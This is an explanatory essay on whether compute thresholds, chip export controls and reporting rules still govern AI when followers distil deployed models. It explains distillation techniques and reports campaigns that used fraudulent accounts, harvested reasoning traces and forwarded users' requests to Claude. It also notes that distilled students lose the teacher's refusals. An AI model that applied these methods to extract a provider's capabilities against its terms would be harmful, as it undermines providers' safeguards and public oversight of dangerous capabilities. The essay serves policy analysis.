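# Does compute-based AI governance still work when models can learn from deployed models?

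## Compute-based governance and the assumption behind it

Compute-based governance regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power used to build it. The European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and an executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required companies to report their largest training runs. These policies assume that a model with dangerous capabilities takes a great deal of computation to produce, so a government can monitor or limit the danger through the computation required.

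Distillation casts doubt on the assumption. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). When the teacher is a leading model that any customer can query, a developer with far fewer chips than the leader may be able to obtain much of its capability. The case for compute-based governance depends on how much capability such a developer can obtain, at what cost, and how long after the leader, all of which are empirical questions.

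### Training compute

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts little by little as it processes text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate the difference between this total and a chip's speed with Nvidia's A100 data-centre chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. Running at that rate for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

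Developers can estimate the total before training begins. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text, then

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute. The derivation in *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-writing model, shows where the six comes from. As the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass costs about twice as much, because it has to compute gradients for both the weights and the inputs, and so adds another 4N. That gives 6N operations per token, and 6ND for the whole text.

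The approximation goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). It leaves out, among other things, most of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the tokens before it. That computation is small unless the text is very long relative to the width of the model. The formula is also inaccurate for designs in which some layers do not run on every token, so the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), which describes one such design, counts the operations per token directly. Such errors rarely matter to a regulator who wants to know whether a model took 10²³ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

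The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example, reproduced in the news site PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the formula: 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²². That is roughly 400 A100 GPUs running at peak speed for a week. The EU's threshold for its heaviest duties, 10²⁵ FLOP, is about 130 times higher. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 6,000 times the Commission's example. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

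### Why compute attracts regulators

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for governing AI through compute. The paper, which has nineteen authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, argues that compute matters for capability and is unusually easy to govern.

The evidence for the first part comes from scaling laws, which researchers found by training models of many sizes. As developers add compute, data and parameters, a model's prediction error (its "loss") falls smoothly, roughly along a power law. Performance on particular tasks is less predictable and can jump. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that each link is loose, and they call the resulting proxy "very crude". *The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes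 a sharper criticism. It objects to moving from the claim that compute is a practical bottleneck for frontier research to the claim that compute measures how readily a model could serve as a weapon. It argues that the second claim caught on largely because it suits export control, where officials already write thresholds, license shipments and audit infrastructure.

The second part of the case rests on four properties.

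Large-scale compute is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a power connection. This helps outsiders estimate a data centre's capacity. In November 2026, Ben Cottier estimated that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). It is harder to find out what runs inside a data centre, and Sastry and colleagues concede that most large ones house general-purpose hardware.

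Compute is also *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. But once someone publishes data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is *quantifiable* because inspectors can count chips, and chips have rated speeds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running a finished model). Nobody can measure research talent in a similar way.

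Finally, the chips come from a *concentrated supply chain*. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. This is the property most likely to lapse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) treats the concentration as something the whole structure depends on but that may not last, and points to China's sustained investment in its own chip industry.

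Sastry and colleagues also rate the other ingredients of AI on these properties, along with the finished product:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply-chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

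The last row is the relevant one for distillation. Compute is easy to govern, but the resulting model is hard to detect, hard to quantify and only moderately excludable. Governing compute avoids the difficulty of governing models directly. This works as long as nobody can use one model to make another without again needing the governed compute.

### Three instruments and their purposes

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer scrutiny, but argue that the threshold alone should generally not determine which safeguards a model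 needs.

Chip controls apply earlier, by restricting who can buy the hardware. In October 2022 the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI and tightened controls on the equipment used to make them. It revised the rules a year later.

Reporting rules require companies to tell a government what they are training or what hardware they have. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered training runs above 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters above a certain capacity. It was revoked in January 2025. Ansari notes a weakness in both the European and American rules: they rely on developers' own figures, and no government has set up an independent technical check.

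Sastry and colleagues distinguish three purposes for these instruments. *Visibility* means knowing who is building and using advanced AI. *Allocation* means influencing who can build it, and when. *Enforcement* means being able to act against those who break the rules, for instance by having cloud companies cut off a developer that skips a required audit. One instrument can serve several purposes. Reporting mainly serves visibility and chip controls mainly serve allocation, while a threshold serves visibility and also supports enforcement by determining which developers the rules apply to.

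### The argument for failure

The case that distillation defeats all this can be put in four steps:

1. The instruments work only if dangerous capability requires large training compute.
2. A follower (a developer that arrives at a level of capability after the leader) can reach near-frontier capability with far less training compute by learning from deployed models.
3. That learning cannot be prevented.
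4. So the instruments fail.

Defenders of compute governance largely accept the first premise. Sastry and colleagues write that the approach is more effective when a capability requires a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. They also admit exceptions. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model, predicted the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level after fewer than 10²³ operations of training, and general compute rules would not catch such models. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers a stricter policy, an international ban on training above a threshold, and gives two conditions for it. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and any model that a developer can train below the threshold must be harmless.

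Heim and Koessler also list resistance to evasion as an advantage of compute as a measure. They say a developer cannot simply use less compute and keep the same capability, but only "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". A developer who distils an existing model can keep the architecture and change what the new model learns from. Whether or not that counts as a new training algorithm, it is a deliberate way to use less compute, and Heim and Koessler's distinction between gradual technical progress and active circumvention does not obviously cover it.

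The second premise resembles an older objection, that better algorithms have long been reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett collects estimates of this reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The standard reply comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, performance depends on how much a developer spends on compute, how many operations a dollar buys, and how efficiently the algorithm turns operations into performance. Improving either kind of efficiency has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance, even for the biggest spender. The leaders therefore stay ahead while their old capabilities spread. *International Security Applications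 of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same reply and concludes that governing the moving frontier, instead of defending a fixed limit on capability, will probably be enough.

This reply applies only partly to distillation. A better algorithm helps everyone who adopts it, whereas distillation from a stronger model helps only developers who have access to one, and the leader has no stronger rival to learn from. The leader can still distil its own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Distillation between developers therefore has a strong access effect and a much weaker performance effect, so it should narrow the gap between the leader and its rivals, which ordinary efficiency gains do not necessarily do. Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that developers have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. When they relax this assumption,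 they consider paid access to a model, publication of its weights and theft. They observe that with paid access the developer keeps control of the interaction, but the developer does not control a new model that a customer trains on the answers.

None of this establishes the premise. Ansari, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists distillation among the techniques that yield comparable capability for substantially less compute. That could describe a follower that matches the leader on everything with a hundredth of the compute, or one that matches it on a few benchmarks with half the compute. These would be very different problems for a regulator.

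The argument would still hold with a weaker third premise, that prevention is too incomplete or too slow to matter. The third premise may also be true of only some models, because a company that serves a model from its own computers can refuse customers, but one that has published the weights cannot take them back.

### What would count as failure

The first premise is also ambiguous. "Requires large training compute" can mean that *somebody* must use that much compute before the capability exists anywhere, or that *everybody* who wants the capability must use it. The first reading remains mostly true under distillation, because a student model needs a teacher model that somebody had to train. Distillation challenges the second reading, and some governance instruments depend on that reading more than others.

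Pilz and colleagues give an example of three developers, with large, moderate and very small budgets, who are all trying to reach some "Capability X". The developer with the largest budget gets there first, then the second, and eventually the third, an individual. Suppose a reporting rule covers every training run of the size that the first developer needed. The government learns of that run in time to ask for tests, and if the tests find the capability, it has warning that others will follow. It has this warning even if the second developer later uses distillation to reach the same capability unseen, with far less compute than the threshold. The rule has worked as a way to catch the first developer to reach the capability, though it has done nothing to stop the spread. If the purpose had been to keep Capability X from the second developer, as it is with a chip control when that developer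 is in a rival country, the same outcome would be a failure.

Sastry and colleagues frame the question as one of "relative versus absolute capabilities". If what matters is who has the best model, a follower that always lags behind is tolerable. If a capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, such as substantial help with designing a pathogen, a follower that reaches it is a threat even if the leader has since built something better. Barnett is concerned with this second case, and argues that nobody should train a catastrophically dangerous model because, once it exists, its weights are easy to copy and no state can prove to another that it has deleted them. Distillation threatens this strict policy less than milder ones, provided the ban comes early enough, because followers cannot learn from a dangerous model that no developer has trained. Better algorithms might still let a follower reach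 the dangerous capability using less compute than the threshold.

Chip controls could probably at most delay the spread of a harmful capability, which is a goal between catching its first arrival and preventing any spread at all. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's defences depend on the time between when a large developer discovers such a capability and when malicious or irresponsible actors get it. In that time, for example, software companies can patch the flaws a new model can find. Controls on compute are still useful if distillation shortens the interval from two years to one, but they help very little if it shortens it to a few weeks, even when every leading developer has filed its reports on time.

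## How a new model learns from a deployed one

How much distillation shortens that interval depends on what a follower can get from another developer's model. Researchers devised the technique to shrink their own models, and Google still makes its Gemini Flash models this way, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee. A company distilling its own model can inspect everything that model computes. A follower that queries a rival's hosted model, which runs only on the provider's computers, usually gets only text.

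### Matching probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and its standard form. It focused on classifiers, networks that give each label in a fixed set a probability of being the correct one for an input. The probabilities of the wrong labels are also informative. Given a picture of a BMW, a classifier may assign only a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but that is still many times the probability it assigns to "carrot". A student model trained on all of the teacher model's probabilities learns something about how the teacher generalises, which it would not learn from the correct label alone.

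These small probabilities are often so close to zero that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise a setting called the temperature. A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each label and turns the logits into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of label i and T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 2 and −2. At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.97%, 0.03% and 0.0006%. At T = 5 they are 77%, 16% and 7%, in the same order but large enough to matter.

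The student then trains to reduce a loss with two parts:

L = α T² H(p, q) + (1 − α) H(y, q′)

Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the high temperature T, q′ is the student's at T = 1, and y is the correct label. H is the cross-entropy, H(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log bᵢ, which measures how badly the probabilities b predict a. The weight α sets the balance between the teacher term and the label term, and results were generally best with most of the weight on the teacher term. Raising the temperature reduces the teacher term's effect on the student by a factor of about T², so the term is multiplied by T² to compensate. At very high temperatures, the method amounts to training the student to match the teacher's logits directly.

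Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one that trained alone made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against a label it had never seen, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test images. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

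### Learning from text

A language model is also a classifier, whose labels are all the tokens it could generate next. A follower could apply the 2015 method directly if it had the full list of probabilities at each step, but a hosted model normally returns only the tokens it generates. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and describes most of today's distillation as training on synthetic data. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for leading developers, similarly distinguishes authorised distillation, which can use the teacher's internal probabilities, from unauthorised distillation, which breaks the provider's terms or access rules and often has only the outputs.

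The follower trains its student to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is token number t of the answer and y₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it. This is the ordinary loss for training a language model on text. It is also closely related to the 2015 loss. If the teacher picks each token at random according to its probabilities p, then the average of −log q over many picks is exactly H(p, q) at a temperature of 1. Each token of text is one noisy sample from a distribution that the follower cannot see. Enough samples would reveal the distribution, but the follower needs many more examples than it would with the probabilities themselves, which is one reason to collect answers by the million.

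In CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Washington think tank identifies four uses for a teacher's output, at different stages of training.

The broadest method is synthetic data, where the follower prompts the teacher to write problems, solutions, code or whole scenarios, and then trains on them. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a small example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

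Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, are more valuable than answers alone because they give the student a whole method to imitate. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that answers without traces would be very hard to train on. Providers usually hide traces or show only a summary. Developers use them in supervised fine-tuning, the stage after pretraining in which a model imitates chosen example answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that Alibaba collected Claude's traces and used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Lambert says this kind of imitation is why Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude.

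A teacher can also clean data that the follower already has, by removing duplicates, junk and subtle errors of reasoning. Lambert thinks most distillation is of this fairly benign kind, in which a developer uses a great many tokens to get a few good ones. The Chinese developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, used Claude to clean reasoning traces for its GLM models in 770,609 exchanges (each a prompt and its response) over ten days, by Anthropic's count.

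### Scoring the student's own attempts

The remaining use is grading. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for successful attempts. CNAS contrasts checking a sum, which a short program can do, with checking that an entire codebase has been converted to another programming language with every feature intact, which takes a highly capable model. A follower can send its student's attempts to a leading model with a list of criteria and use the grades as rewards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude this way.

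Lambert doubts that this has had much effect, because the reported samples were few, model-graded rewards are messy, and nobody can afford to use the strongest models as graders for a whole training run. He thinks it more likely that DeepSeek was running a small experiment or starting to train its own grading model. Training its own grader would matter more than he allows, since a follower can then use that grader as often as its hardware permits. Anthropic has since reported that Zhipu and Xiaomi also used Claude to judge answers.

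A grade is a thin signal, often a single number for an answer of several thousand tokens. On-policy distillation supplies a score for every token. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it has just written itself. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher, instead of writing its own answer, computes the probability p that it would have given to each token of the student's. Training then reduces the average, over the student's own answers, of

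Σₜ [ log q(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) − log p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ]

where q is the student's probability. If the student wrote a token that the teacher considers very unlikely, that token adds a large penalty, so the correction falls close to the place where the answer went wrong. A student that only imitates the teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher's text does not contain them.

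On-policy distillation requires p, the probability that the teacher assigns to the student's text. A customer can see what a hosted model writes, but normally can't get the probability it assigns to text it didn't write. In its simplest form, the method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. It is therefore mainly open to developers that run the teacher themselves, either because they built it or because it is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

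The Frontier Model Forum describes a workaround that needs only the teacher's text output. The follower gives the same prompts to the teacher and the student, trains a third model to tell their answers apart, and rewards the student when the third model fails. This gives the student feedback on its own answers, but only on how closely they resemble the teacher's.

### What the student has to supply

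All of these methods require a student that already has a good command of language and broad knowledge. For the Shanghai researchers, 10,750 examples were enough because Alibaba had already pretrained Qwen2.5-72B, meaning it had trained the model to predict enormous quantities of text. A follower can add a teacher's output to its pretraining data, but it still has to do the pretraining or start from a base model that someone else has published.

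The follower must also do its own reinforcement learning. The student attempts each task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Lambert notes that generating these attempts uses most of the compute, and that another model's attempts cannot replace them. He describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process, and expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning contributes more of a model's final performance.

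A coding model needs an environment in which to make its attempts, such as a working copy of a program with tests that check whether its changes succeed. The teacher's transcripts show how it solved a problem, but they do not contain the software it was working in. A leading model can help build environments too, which lowers this barrier. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to develop reinforcement-learning environments, Zhipu used it to write tasks and tests, and Xiaomi used it to reconstruct developers' working environments from records of their sessions.

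Even fine-tuning on good answers can make a student model worse, and Lambert reports many cases where this happened unexpectedly. OpenThoughts and Olmo, two leading projects that publish their training data, have struggled to benefit from the strongest available teachers, and a smaller model has often been the better teacher. A follower with unlimited access to the best model would therefore still need to do research on how to learn from it.

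The student does not learn the teacher's safeguards either. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a follower that collects answers about coding and mathematics collects few refusals. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a student can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over. Anthropic gives no figures, and it has a commercial interest in keeping competitors from copying Claude. But the finding is plausible, and if it holds, a provider cannot prevent a student from gaining dangerous capabilities simply by refusing to answer dangerous questions.

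### Transfer at second hand

A follower can learn from the leader's model without querying it. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed capabilities from an American model, other Chinese developers can distil them from that developer's model. If the first developer publishes its weights, as many Chinese developers do, the others can run its model on their own machines. This model is weaker than the American one but much easier to learn from, because running it themselves gives them the full probabilities and lets them use on-policy distillation, neither of which the hosted American model offered.

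This makes dependence on the leader hard to trace. Lambert mentions the charge of "distillation washing", which is that open-weight models serve to pass on what their developers took from Claude or GPT. He thinks developers who train on open-weight models may just prefer teachers they can modify and experiment with.

### The reported campaigns

In 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to the legal and policy site Just Security. Anthropic says OpenAI has drawn attention to such activity since early 2025. In February 2026, three leading developers published or submitted evidence. OpenAI sent a memo to a House of Representatives committee accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", as quoted in Mahmood's testimony to the same committee. Google documented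 one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at reasoning traces but did not say who was behind it, according to CNAS.

Anthropic gave the most detail. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million on similar subjects, along with data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

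Lambert estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, a figure nobody outside Anthropic can check. The fine-tuning dataset of Olmo 3, an open model from Lambert's own institute, has about 20 billion tokens. CNAS compares the total with the fine-tuning data of DeepSeek's R1 model, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens, and concludes that even a one-third share would be larger "by orders of magnitude". That overstates the difference, and the companies did not take equal shares. On Lambert's assumption, MiniMax collected 20 to 50 times as many tokens as the R1 dataset contains, while DeepSeek collected 1.5 to 3.8 billion, fewer than the R1 dataset contains. Lambert judged that DeepSeek's use of Claude would have a negligible effect on its next model.

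Later reports describe much larger volumes. In a letter to US lawmakers, summarised by Lawfare, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic's September report raised the figure for Alibaba again and covered several other developers:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main uses that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|---|
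| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces for fine-tuning; help with AI research |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Answering customers' requests; reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Answering customers' requests; reasoning traces |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Mostly cleaning collected traces; also grading |
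| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replaying users' sessions to make training data |

The rows cover different periods, so they do not provide a ranking. But in two weeks in July, DeepSeek produced about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February, so Lambert's conclusion about the earlier campaign may not hold for later models.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed the answers back and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. This would have given them realistic prompts as well as answers, and Lambert says that good prompts are now often the hardest part of a fine-tuning dataset to obtain. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Such purchases generate no new traffic for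 a provider to count, so the published totals probably understate how much material is circulating. But the totals also count all exchanges equally, even though one in which Claude grades an answer or tidies a trace teaches the student much less than one in which it produces a new solution to a hard problem.

### Official accusations and replies

The US government took up the complaint in April 2026, when a White House memorandum by Michael Kratsios, quoted by CNAS, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate campaigns to distil American models. Kratsios also questioned how well the resulting models would last. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes him as writing that, as providers got better at stopping distillation, developers who relied on it should have "little confidence" in their models.

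On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies allege that DeepSeek has run distillation campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, a much stronger claim than counts of exchanges could support. They are more cautious about the Chinese state, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

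None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had also not responded publicly to Anthropic's February allegations when the trade publication TechInformed covered them. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Anthropic, Toner and CNAS don't dispute that distillation is common, and all call it legitimate in itself. They object to the use of false accounts and the breach of terms of service, which a general defence of distillation does not address.

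Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. According to Reuters' investigation, at talks in Chengdu in July they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

In the same investigation, Reuters also gathered evidence independent of the accusers. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Much of this was done openly. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described how they trained smaller Qwen models on non-Chinese material that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had written, after first improving and grading it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong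 University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using plans written by GPT-4o to train a small model to organise teams of AI agents. Chinese companies have built software to automate distillation and employ specialists to prepare the data.

These projects transferred particular skills to smaller models, a more modest aim than matching a frontier model in every skill. Chinese government policy has a similar emphasis. In January 2026 eight Chinese agencies published guidance that supports distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, and Reuters found no official instruction to distil American models. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by the companies whose models they copied.

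## How much training compute distillation saves

Distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, is unusually well documented. DeepSeek also released six smaller models distilled from R1 and has reported how much data they learned from and how much compute R1 took to train.

### One student of DeepSeek-R1

To make the student R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters that Alibaba had already pretrained and published. It fine-tuned this model on 804,745 examples, about three-quarters of them mathematics and coding problems. The examples average 5,355 tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, so the whole set contains about 4.3 billion tokens. (The figure of 6.4 billion that CNAS cites comes from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*,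 which assumed 8,000 tokens per example.) The 6ND formula gives the cost of one pass through the data:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

One pass over 6.4 billion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. DeepSeek made two or three passes, so the fine-tuning took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly what ten A100 chips running at peak speed can do in a week. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 itself took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2,000 times as much.

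That ratio leaves out the base model. Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 family on 18 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), and for 32 billion parameters this comes to

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training the student took nearly 90% as much compute as training its teacher, and fine-tuning made up less than a thousandth of the student's total.

Even the remaining 10% or so may not be a real saving. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the first phase of reinforcement learning added another 6 × 10²³, assuming that R1 generated 65,536 answers at each training step. DeepSeek has since reported 512 per step, and about a hundredth as many answers over the whole run as Epoch AI had assumed.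 Reinforcement learning would then have taken something like 10²² FLOP, and the teacher's total would be slightly below its student's. The 6ND formula is too rough to show which of two such close totals is larger, but it is accurate enough to rule out a large saving.

In this case, distillation replaced the reinforcement learning. That stage takes longer than its operation count suggests, because chips run inefficiently while a model is generating text. DeepSeek spent 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s turning its base model into R1, including 5,000 to create the fine-tuning data. This was still only about 5% of the time it had spent on pretraining.

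DeepSeek also tested whether reinforcement learning alone could match distillation. It gave the same Qwen base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no examples from R1. The resulting model solved 47.0% of problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, while the distilled model solved 72.6%. On a set of programming problems, the scores were 40.2% and 57.2%. The gap was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the scores were 55.0% and 62.1%. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on its distilled models, but says that adding it could improve them substantially.

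In this case, distillation saved an enormous amount of compute in training from an existing base model, but almost none of the total once pretraining is counted. A developer that can download a suitable base model needs only the 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and the data, while one that has to pretrain its own needs over a thousand times more compute. DeepSeek also had better data than most followers can get. It had R1's complete reasoning traces, which providers of hosted models usually hide, and it kept only correct solutions to the reasoning problems.

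### From one student to a general estimate

In its 2026 essay, Epoch AI asks whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up with them. That gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The essay's evidence includes the scores of different-sized models distilled from R1. The table adds an estimate of pretraining compute from the 6ND formula, assuming that every Qwen model was trained on all 18 trillion tokens.

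| Model | Parameters used per token | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
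| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.2 × 10²⁴ | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. On MATH, a set of competition problems that strong models now find easy, the 7-billion-parameter student keeps 95% of the score of its teacher, R1, with about a quarter of the compute. On GPQA Diamond, a four-way multiple-choice test, it keeps only 69%, and the smallest student scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI's standard for a successful transfer is about 95% of the teacher's performance across a broad range of tests. Even the largest student misses this standard on AIME and GPQA, although its total compute is as large as R1's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to distillation, since the students had no reinforcement learning and R1 has a more efficient design.

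Epoch AI therefore also looks at models with broader abilities. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Because the models are the same size, it also used a sixth of the training compute. But distillation was only one part of the training recipe, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from larger ones, plausibly have several times fewer parameters and score only a little worse on many tests. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons, but the mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

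Epoch AI concludes from this that distillation can cut the training compute needed for a broad set of abilities several-fold, but probably not ten-fold. It calls this conclusion weak. A developer that wants only a few specific skills could save much more. If the broad saving were five-fold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the performance of one with half the leader's compute.

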